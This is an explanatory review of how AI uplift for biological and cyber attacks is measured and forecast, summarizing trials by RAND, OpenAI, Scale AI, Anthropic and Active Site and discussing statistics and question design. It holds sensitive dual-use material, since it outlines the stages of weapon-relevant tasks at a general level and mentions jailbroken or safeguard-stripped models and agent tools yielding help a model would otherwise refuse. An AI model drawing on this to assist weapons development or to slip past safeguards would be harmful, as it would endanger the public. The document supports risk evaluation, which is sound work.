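# Forecasting how much AI will help people do dangerous things over the next one to two years

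## What is being forecast, and how to state the question

AI systems that explain biology or write software can help a vaccine researcher or a network engineer, but they can also help someone build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Uplift is how much more successful people are at a task with an AI system than comparable people are without one. Since 2023, AI developers, governments and independent researchers have tried to measure uplift at dangerous tasks, mainly in biology and cyber attacks. They also try to forecast it one or two years ahead, because developers need time to build safeguards (measures that limit misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests) before a model makes them necessary.

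The main tool is the human uplift study, an experiment that compares people with and without AI on the same task. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign participants to the groups at random, so they can attribute a difference in results to the AI. The control group works without AI but can usually use the internet.

Organizations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, lists several. RAND, an American research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI safety institute uses it with bad actors and harmful tasks in mind. OpenAI has used it for how much one model version improves on another, a comparison that involves no people. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 people with experience of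 running uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term "uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find that AI does not improve people's performance.

### Ability, uplift and harm

People who argue about AI and weapons often confuse three quantities: what a model can do alone, what people can do with it, and how much more likely harm becomes.

A model's capability on its own is the easiest thing to measure. Researchers score its answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. In early 2025, according to METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, a laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed the core tasks from end to end. These findings can both be true because a novice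 may not know what to ask, may fail to spot a wrong answer, or may lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Some of the information a model provides can also be found by searching the web, so the control group has access to it too.

The gap between what a model can do alone and what people achieve with it also appears in work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them. For this reason, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every study include people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Without the AI-alone condition, nobody can tell whether a participant contributed anything or passed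 on the model's answer.

A model can even give expert-level instruction without producing material uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. In chemistry, 69 percent of the expert reviewers' ratings put the model's instruction at expert level or above, but the plans still fell short of the study's test for material uplift, which only the radiological plans met.

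The probability of harm depends on more than uplift. At its simplest, the expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, and uplift affects the second factor. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that information alone may not overcome the need for a laboratory and dangerous materials. The number of attempts is a separate unknown, and it could rise if people come to believe that AI makes success likely. A trial cannot measure this effect because all its participants have agreed to try.

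### From a vague question to one that can be scored

If one forecaster answers 90 percent and another answers 5 percent to the question "Will AI make it much easier to build a biological weapon in the next two years?", they may not disagree. The first could be thinking of whether AI will cut a graduate student's reading time, and the second of whether it will raise an untrained person's chance of causing an epidemic. The question's author has to specify six things to make them answer the same question.

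The term "non-expert" covers a wide range of actors. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and maximum level of expertise for each field. In biology, participants had completed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the life sciences.

Researchers cannot ethically have people carry out the dangerous task itself, so they use stand-ins such as a written plan, a harmless laboratory procedure, or a simulated computer network. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, who was running a cybersecurity study, worried that no one should care about the uplift measured on a simulated network if the network is unrealistic. Another warned that a null result on one pathway does not rule out the pathways that nobody studied. Vaccaro and colleagues would let researchers generalize from a stand-in only after results on it predict results on similar tasks. They suggest that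 it explain at least a quarter of the variation in those results, which is a low bar because it allows up to three quarters to go unexplained.

The same model can show large or small uplift depending on what the control group has. The Frontier Model Forum recorded that in 2025, OpenAI's policy compared its models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic's with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon's with whatever else was publicly available. If each new model is compared with the last public one and is only slightly better, each shows little uplift even as the absolute ability of its users climbs. Comparing with a fixed year avoids this problem, but that year's tools become less like the ones an attacker would have. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, points out that search engines now have AI built in, so "internet only" no longer describes a single condition. Zhang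 and colleagues had their control group use a search setting that leaves out the AI summaries.

Some developers leave out the internet-only group. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared plans novices made with its new model, Beam, against plans made with Kimi K3, an existing model. This is a sensible way to estimate what one more release adds when Kimi K3 is already available. It does not measure uplift as defined above, because every participant has an AI. If both models helped novices greatly and equally, the trial would show no difference.

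A forecast has to name the AI models, or a rule for choosing them, and say whether their safeguards are on. Gupta and colleagues tested a model before release and found material uplift in the radiological field. They changed the training and the filters, and when they tested it again, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds, so the finding depended on which version was tested. The tools around a model matter too. According to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, software that lets a model plan and call other programs can make the model more capable, and can even yield help that the model would refuse to give on its own.

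*The measure of success.* Developers' policies use the terms "significant," "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that each company must judge for itself what those words mean. Gupta and colleagues set an explicit rule in advance, which readers can examine and challenge more easily than a word like "significant." They counted uplift as material if a score rose by at least 10 percent of its scale, if the rise was unlikely to be due to chance by the usual 5 percent standard, and if both conditions held for plans written from scratch with AI and for existing plans revised with it. The 10 percent threshold is debatable, but the revision test has a more serious flaw. The same people revised their own plans on a second day, and no group did so without AI, so extra time could account for some of the gain.

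*The date.* One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people confuse how well users do with AI today and how well they would do a few years after a model's launch, once they have had practice. Those are separate forecasts, and the second will often be higher.

With the six parts filled in, the vague question might become this one:

| Part | Vague version | Version that can be scored |
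|---|---|---|
| Actor | "people" | Adults with at least one university biology course and no biology degree |
| Task | "build a biological weapon" | A harmless laboratory stand-in, chosen before the trial |
| Control group | none | Internet access with AI features blocked |
| AI | "AI" | Internet access plus the top model on a named public ranking on the day the trial begins, safeguards off |
| Measure | "much easier" | Share of participants who finish within eight weeks, judged by graders who do not know who had AI |
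| Date | "in the next two years" | First randomized trial of at least 200 people to begin in 2027 and report by the end of 2028 |

The forecaster then gives a probability that the success rate with AI will exceed the rate without it by at least 10 percentage points. The question writer can also ask about thresholds of 0, 5 and 20 points to see how uncertain the forecaster is about the size of the difference. If nobody runs such a trial, the question is void. This introduces a small bias, because funders may be more willing to pay for a trial when they already suspect a large effect.

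Researchers should be able to report the trial's result in the same terms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template sentence with blanks for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the effect size and its margin of error, the outcome, the comparison and the period. A claim that doesn't fit the template probably goes beyond the evidence.

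### Two ways to state the size of uplift

Suppose 4 of 100 people succeed at a task without AI and 12 of another 100 succeed with it. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, or 12% ÷ 4% = 3. The percentage-point difference is the first rate minus the second, or 12 − 4 = 8 points. "AI triples success" and "AI adds eight points" both describe this result, but they leave quite different impressions.

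The ratio does not show how common success is. It is 3 whether success rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 or from 30 percent to 90 percent. It also has a ceiling that depends on the control group's success rate. If 40 percent succeed without AI, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5. The ratio is also unstable when success rates are low. If 2 people in the control group had succeeded instead of 4, the ratio would have doubled to 6, while the difference would have risen only from 8 percentage points to 10. For the original figures, the standard formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of about 1 (no effect) to about 9.

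Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless propose the ratio as the main measure of uplift, because lay readers can understand it and because it has no units, which allows comparison between studies that score different things. When no one in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, and they treat this as a warning that AI has made an impossible task possible. That is reasonable for a task that truly cannot be done unaided, but in a trial of ordinary size, chance can too easily produce an infinite ratio. If none of 100 people in the control group succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and a single lucky success in the AI group would make the ratio infinite. The ratio is also unreliable for comparing studies, because many scores have no natural zero. A rise from 4 to 6 on a scale that starts at 0 gives a ratio of 1.5, but if the same scale starts at 1,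 the rise is from 5 to 7 and the ratio is 1.4.

The percentage-point difference has the opposite weakness. A rise from 4 to 12 percent and a rise from 80 to 88 percent are both 8 points, but in the first case most of the people who succeed do so because of AI, and in the second hardly any do. The difference also looks negligible for rare events, even when it matters. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 adds only 0.2 points, but across 10,000 attempts it means 30 successes instead of 10. To avoid these problems, a study or forecast can give both success rates and the number of people each is based on, so that readers can work out either figure themselves.

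### Why one to two years

The forecast horizon depends on how long it takes to build safeguards and run studies. In its lessons from the 153-person laboratory trial, METR observes that recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a forecast that looks only three months ahead would come too late to be of much use. The trial took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models during its eight weeks of laboratory work. Because the models in such a study are old by the time it is published, even estimating today's uplift requires projecting from past measurements.

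Uncertainty about any growth rate compounds, which makes forecasts much further ahead less useful. Suppose, as an invented example, that some measure of AI ability doubles at a steady pace, and forecasters agree only that the doubling time is between four and eight months. After one year, the measure will have grown between about 3-fold and 8-fold. After two years, the range is 8-fold to 64-fold. After four years, it is 64-fold to 4,096-fold, which is too wide to be much help in making a decision. A short horizon also lets forecasters learn fairly soon whether they were right.

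Two years is too short a forecast period for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) can be downloaded. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and accepting somewhat higher risk in between, reasoning that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. This works only if the developer still controls the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep the model indefinitely and keep getting better at using it, so the relevant period is as long as the model stays useful to an attacker.

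### Whose uplift matters

People disagree most sharply about which actors the question should cover. Many researchers and developers concentrate on novices, while others think people with some scientific training deserve more attention. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its member companies fully agreed in 2025 only on the importance of low-skilled actors, although several of their policies also covered highly skilled ones.

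The first reason to focus on novices is that there are so many of them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who fears that powerful AI will make its intelligence available to malicious but otherwise average people, and that there may be many of them. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to the limits of technology, and predicts that many people and groups will be willing if those limits fall away. In a hypothetical country with 100 million adults without relevant training and 1 million with it, if one person in a million in each group wants to cause mass death, there are 100 untrained would-be attackers and 1 trained one. The trained group is then the greater threat only if its one attacker is more than 100 times as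 likely to succeed as each untrained one.

That can easily happen, however, when an attack has many steps. If a novice gets through each step with probability 0.5 and a trained attacker with probability 0.9, then over ten steps the novice succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰) and the trained attacker about 35 times in 100 (0.9¹⁰). The ratio is roughly 360, so the lone trained attacker is more dangerous than the hundred novices. Over five steps the ratio is only about 19, and the hundred novices are the greater danger. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) presents a fuller model of this kind, with actors ranging from individuals with few resources to powerful organizations. It concludes that the likely perpetrator of an attack is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but that weak actors quickly become the likelier perpetrators as the number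 of necessary steps falls. AI could cause this shift by removing steps or making each one easier. In the ten-step example, raising the novice's chance at each step from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the ratio from 360 to about 12.

Those who would rather study trained people argue that someone who already manages most of the steps needs help with only a few. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. On this view, people with partial training will be able to finish a dangerous task some time before people with no background can, so a developer who waits for a positive novice trial will have waited too long. Trained people can also be malicious. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that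 killed five people in 2001.

The other side replies that such cases are very rare. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological sciences each year, and that hardly any attacks have followed. Gupta and colleagues, who excluded anyone with a relevant degree, add that skilled people can already plan an attack without AI, and that developers' policies are about the people whom a model newly enables. This point is fair for a weapons specialist but much weaker for a graduate who knows some of the steps and would get stuck on the rest. Gupta and colleagues also argue that including skilled people would inflate the measured effect. That does not hold for a trial with a proper control group, because both groups would include equally skilled people and their existing skill would cancel out.

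Practical difficulty has probably shaped the research as much as principle has. METR notes that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define for novel research than for an established procedure, and that the work needs closer oversight. It still urges researchers to start piloting such studies now. Because experts' skills vary, researchers could have each person do matched tasks with and without AI, then compare that person's two sets of results.

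Part of the dispute is about labels. OpenAI's 2025 policy called anyone with a basic relevant technical background a "novice." Gupta and colleagues' non-experts included students partway through a biology degree, who are close to the people the other camp wants to study. A forecast that says only "novices" therefore leaves much of the dispute unresolved. If the forecast is meant to warn developers in time, people with partial training look like the better group to ask about, since they should reach the threshold earlier. Novices matter more for judging how many people could follow, and how long that would take.

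Both camps mostly picture an individual attacker. An article in TIME argues that focusing on a lone terrorist with a virus leaves terrorist groups and states dangerously under-examined. Trials will not easily fill that gap, because researchers cannot recruit members of a weapons program and must use students and professionals instead.

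## Measuring present uplift on written tasks

Most evidence on uplift comes from trials in which people at computers answer difficult questions or write a plan, and graders score their work. A trial can finish in days, so a developer can run one between training a model and releasing it.

### How to run a study

Recruitment and pay can both affect how much uplift a study measures. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds to identify biology novices. Some of the novices had already tested language models or written prompts for a living, which probably made them better than most people at getting help from AI. Most participants in the question-and-answer tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. This gave the control group little reason to cheat by using AI, but it also gave everyone little reason to persist with hard questions as a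 determined attacker would.

Researchers either randomly assign people to work with or without AI, or compare each person's results with and without it. The second method needs fewer participants, but people may use what AI taught them on one task when they do the next.

The number of participants determines a study's statistical power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. As a rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/d² people for 80 percent power, where d is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). If d is 0.5, each group needs about 64 people. With nine people per group, d has to be about 1.3, meaning the average AI user outscores roughly 90 percent of the control group. Many of the trials described below have groups about that small.

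Developers give participants a "helpful-only" version of a model, with the safeguards removed, to find out how much the model could help someone who got around them. Outside researchers usually have to use the public version. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that even its helpful-only version sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks.

The time limit also affects how much uplift a study measures. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best guess every 30 minutes. On most task sets, the scores of people with AI kept rising while the control group's hardly moved, so the study would have measured less uplift with a shorter limit.

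Graders should not know who had AI, but they can sometimes tell from the writing. In the same study, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and contained many more step-by-step lists. Researchers can reduce this problem by having everyone fill in the same form or by using questions with fixed answers. Fixed-answer questions need no judgment to grade, but they test a narrower skill.

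The choice of score can change a trial's result. A plan that earns 90 percent of the available points but contains one mistake that guarantees failure would raise the average score without raising the success rate. A trial can therefore show large uplift in average points and none in the number of workable plans, so its designers should choose the main score before they see any results.

### The studies of 2024

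The first well-known trials found little uplift. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared plans for a biological attack made by 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, who had either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, whose refusals hindered them.

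OpenAI avoided that problem in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) by supplying a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. It recruited 50 experts with doctoral-level training in biology and 50 students. On a 10-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI judged the overall effect not significant.

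Neither study shows that the models of the time gave no uplift. If OpenAI split each set of 50 evenly, each group had about 25 people. Groups that small can reliably detect only effects of 0.8 standard deviations or more, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The larger gain among experts fits the argument that trained people benefit first, but it is weak evidence because both estimates are so noisy.

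Models have changed a great deal since then. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts the earlier null result on attack plans with the company's own trials of a similar design, in which newer models made a clear difference. The 2024 results are now useful mainly as a baseline for the trend.

### Novices with the models of 2025

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities, published a much broader study in February 2026. Six of its eight sets of biology tasks had short or multiple-choice answers, and the other two required coding or a long sequence of design decisions. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a single question to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants with AI access could use several leading models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude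 Opus 4, and could check one model's answers against another's.

Of the 57 participants, 10 had no science background and answered the questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and some programming experience, and did the longer tasks, usually one each, in a randomly assigned condition.

People with AI scored higher on seven of the eight task sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting questions on which o3 had outscored most virologists. These four results show how much the size of the effect varied:

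| Task | Time limit | Internet only | With AI | Ratio of scores | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 |
| One coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 |

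On another of the coding tasks, both groups scored zero.

Zhang and colleagues report an overall figure of 4.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also report that AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. That is a ratio of only about 3.5, so "4.16 times as accurate" overstates the effect, though it is still large. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since the paper labels the interval that way. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5 percent chance is odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a chance of 18 percent. If the control group's rate stays fixed at 5 percent, the interval corresponds to success rates with AI of about 12 to 27 percent, or risk ratios of about 2.4 to 5.3.

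*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post that its author drafted with AI help, objects that the headline hides how poorly everyone did. Even with AI, novices got more than four in five answers wrong. The complaint about the headline is fair, and the difference of 12 or 13 percentage points should be reported beside the ratio. But the low scores don't show that the novices remained incompetent, because experts without AI scored only 22 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test and 31 percent on the pathogen test. The marking was strict. On several task sets, an answer was correct only if it picked out every true statement, and no false ones, from a list of four to ten. Random guessing on a list of four would succeed once in 16 tries, or 6 percent of the time, so some of the control group's 5 percent may have been luck.

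In the table, scores rose four- or fivefold on questions with a limit of an hour and a half, but did not rise on the 13-hour task. This is evidence against the post's further suggestion that generous time limits, more than better models, explain why this study found so much more uplift than earlier ones.

That task is a poor test of AI's value in any case. The researchers gave both groups the published paper it was based on, which removed the need to search for it, and accidentally left part of the instructions out of the human version. *Novice Uplift?* argues that this task was the only one of the eight that clearly tested dangerous ability. If that is right, the study is strong evidence that AI helps novices answer hard biology questions, but much weaker evidence that it helps them plan anything harmful.

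The same objection applies to the finding on safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 percent of the AI users wrote nothing to suggest difficulty getting past safeguards, and concluded that current protections hardly hinder misuse. Scale AI went a little further in its summary, describing nearly 90 percent of participants as "indicating no meaningful barriers." But most of the questions were unlikely to trigger a safeguard, and participants who never triggered one would have had no difficulty to report.

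Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the virology and pathogen questions. The ten participants without science backgrounds completed close to 400 tasks across six of the eight task sets. That is plenty of data for judging how AI affects answers to these questions, but ten people provide weak evidence about novices in general.

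AI alone sometimes scored much higher than novices using it. On the molecular biology questions, AI alone scored 49 percent and novices with AI scored 25 percent. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 61 and 42 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants trusted the models too little, since 83 percent tried to verify what the models told them and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. The clearest exception to the models' lead was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with AI scored 28 percent and the best model alone scored 21 percent. However, a few participants found some of those questions posted in full online, which may have raised the novices' score.

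### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic has used fewer people, and tasks closer to real misuse. In its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had 8 to 10 contract workers each and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. It lists no comparable trial for the six other developers it covers.

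People using Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the control group, and their plans contained far fewer mistakes that would make the plan fail. These results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stronger safeguards. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model still made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors."

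Later trials tested experts. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model) describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise each had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders used a 96-point rubric and checked 18 places where an error would guarantee failure.

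| Group | Number | Days in which to use the 16 hours | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | n/a | 4.0 |

The control groups had 11 people in the Opus 4.5 trial and 6 in the later one. Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six with only the internet, but none of the 12 produced a complete protocol. The best protocol had two critical failures, and all but two had at least four. Protocols written with the newer Opus model also had more failures than those written with the older one. That could be because its users had one less day, or because ten people are too few to rank two similar models.

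Counting the critical failures in a protocol is useful for forecasting, even though one is enough to make the protocol fail. Suppose, unrealistically, that an error is equally likely at each of the 18 places and that errors are independent. An average of 6.6 failures then implies that about 1 protocol in 3,700 would have none (0.633¹⁸), and an average of 4.3 implies about 1 in 136 (0.761¹⁸). Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable, and an average of 1.8 implies 15 percent (0.9¹⁸). Real errors cluster, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how the share of workable protocols could stay near zero through several generations of models and then rise quickly.

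In a second trial, ten biologists had 16 hours with Mythos Preview to devise a catastrophic scenario. Graders did not judge any plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model would elaborate on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

Over the rest of 2026, control groups became smaller or disappeared. In June, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 by comparing seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. A trial with groups this small can reliably detect only a difference of about two standard deviations or more. The model made arithmetic errors and presented invented quantities as confidently as ones it had looked up. Five teams, each with a biologist, a specialist in operations and a skilled AI user, also wrote plans for a biological catastrophe. All five had the model,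 so there was no control group, and every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic drew its strongest conclusion from a defensive exercise on protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them plant-disease experts, were each paired with an AI specialist and given 16 hours. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease expert outscored all three pairs with one, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had canceled out the experts' advantage. But no teams worked without AI, so we can't tell how large that advantage would have been. The ranking is also weak evidence, because generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialist teams scored slightly higher, although graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'.

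The newest results, for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, rely partly on participants' self-reports. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the system card on two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Thirteen participants in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. People are bad at judging what they would have done without AI, which is why trials have control groups, so these answers show that participants valued the model but don't measure uplift.

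As MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out, Anthropic now asks whether its models can replace scarce experts because it already treats them as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. This shift makes novice uplift harder to forecast. The models have improved considerably since 2025, and Anthropic has not published a comparable trial with non-experts to show how much difference that makes.

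### The gap in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity should be easier to study because participants can carry out the actual task on an isolated network, and success is often easy to score. In a capture-the-flag competition, for example, players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden pieces of text. But there appears to be no good-quality published randomized trial comparing people with and without current AI models on such tasks.

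The available studies lack a proper control group. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed volunteers who used AI during a live 24-hour contest, while AI agents attempted the same challenges on their own. This shows how people with AI compare with AI alone, but not what the volunteers would have achieved unaided. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice for almost a year and compared that person's results on five challenges, using an AI tool, to those of 29 people who had entered the contest the year before. The novice may be unusually talented, and would have learned a good deal in that time even without AI. In 2024, Meta had 62 employees try hacking tasks first without its Llama 3 model and then with it, and found no significant improvement. Because everyone used AI second, its effect is hard to separate from that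 of practice.

A forecaster of cyber uplift therefore has to rely mostly on what models do by themselves. This limits the forecast less than it would in biology, because software can attack a computer without a person's help. But a model's performance by itself doesn't show how much a person of modest skill gains from using it, or whether an expert working with a model achieves more than either would alone.

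### What written tasks miss, and which way they err

Uplift on written tasks probably overstates uplift in practice, partly because a written plan leaves out the physical work. Anthropic emphasized that a perfect score on its virology protocol would still leave a large gap to a successful experiment, because the procedure is difficult even for experts. Written tasks also don't test whether someone could obtain materials or would keep going after months of failure.

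Counts of critical failures may make a written plan look less workable than it would be for a patient person with a laboratory. Participants in a planning trial cannot fix errors after they submit their plans, but someone doing the work would see a step fail and could ask the model why.

Grades can be too high or too low. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. A grader who lacks the right specialty will miss the same errors and give the plan too much credit. A rubric can also be too strict. On one virology planning task that models do alone, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, down from Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric gives points for, not to a loss of ability.

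Participants know which group they are in because there is no placebo for AI. People who know they must work without it may try less hard, which inflates the measured uplift. If some of them secretly use AI anyway, the measured uplift shrinks.

Refusals lower the result. They hampered RAND's participants, and on Zhang and colleagues' 13-hour task, two of the four models tested on their own refused most or all of the questions and scored zero for each refusal. Removing the safeguards avoids this, but the trial then measures what people could do with a stolen model or a jailbroken one (tricked by a user into ignoring its rules), and overstates what most users could get from the public version.

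Inexperience with AI also lowers measured uplift. Even the biologists using Mythos Preview did no better on average than the model working alone. Training helps correct for this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the report of the 153-person laboratory trial, reports that everyone received four hours of AI training before the researchers assigned them to groups. That is much less than the months of daily use many people now have, so a forecast that carries forward the results of inexperienced participants will tend to be too low.

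## Measuring present uplift in the laboratory

In a laboratory trial, researchers compare how well people with and without AI do the physical work that a written plan leaves out. Such trials are needed more now that models outscore experts on most biology benchmarks. When models still scored below experts, a developer could cite the low scores as evidence that its model would not help a novice much, but high scores do not prove that a model would help a novice a lot. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that many benchmark tasks no longer show what new models can do that older ones could not, although some of the harder tasks still do.

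Practical trials are slow and take a lot of organizing. The largest so far, the 153-person trial of 2025, cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to METR, which helped to run it. The team had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval, and recruit and supervise the participants. METR argues that the main obstacle is not money but a shortage of people who can run such a study well. It estimates that two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create. This comparison somewhat understates the relative cost of trials, because anyone can rerun a benchmark on a new model for very little, while a new trial needs new participants. METR responds that models overtake most benchmarks within months, so a benchmark costs more per year of useful life than its initial price suggests.

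### Two small pilots

In 2024, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. It found no evidence of uplift, but all eight did surprisingly well, which left little room for AI to improve on the control group's performance. Anthropic took the result as a hint that tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle than many people suppose, and it helped pay for a larger trial to test this.

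*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-day trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make common laboratory bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five AI users finished, compared with one of the five in the control group. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A final chemical test confirmed the protein for three AI users and two people in the control group. AI therefore tripled the success rate on the first attempt, but led to only one extra success by the other two measures. Staff also gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which probably raised the control group's results.

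The pilot was more informative about how AI fails in a laboratory. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather researchers record in detail where and why each person fails. That is good advice for a study of ten people, but variation between people is also a reason to recruit more of them, and a forecaster still needs an estimate of the effect's size. They also suggest splitting a task into separately scored segments, which is useful in studies of any size, as the next trial showed.

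### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so some of these "novices" resembled the partly trained people other researchers would rather study. The organizers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and 76 to the control group.

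Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety, plus the short AI course. The instructions gave only the goal of each task, so participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, and they earned an hourly wage plus a bonus for completion. AI users could choose among the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety filters off. They also received GPT-5 at the start of the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Firewalls blocked the control group from using AI, including the AI summaries in search results. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

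Three of the five tasks formed the "core," a harmless stand-in for the main laboratory stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers had announced in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three, and nine people did so.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
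| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring the amount of genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

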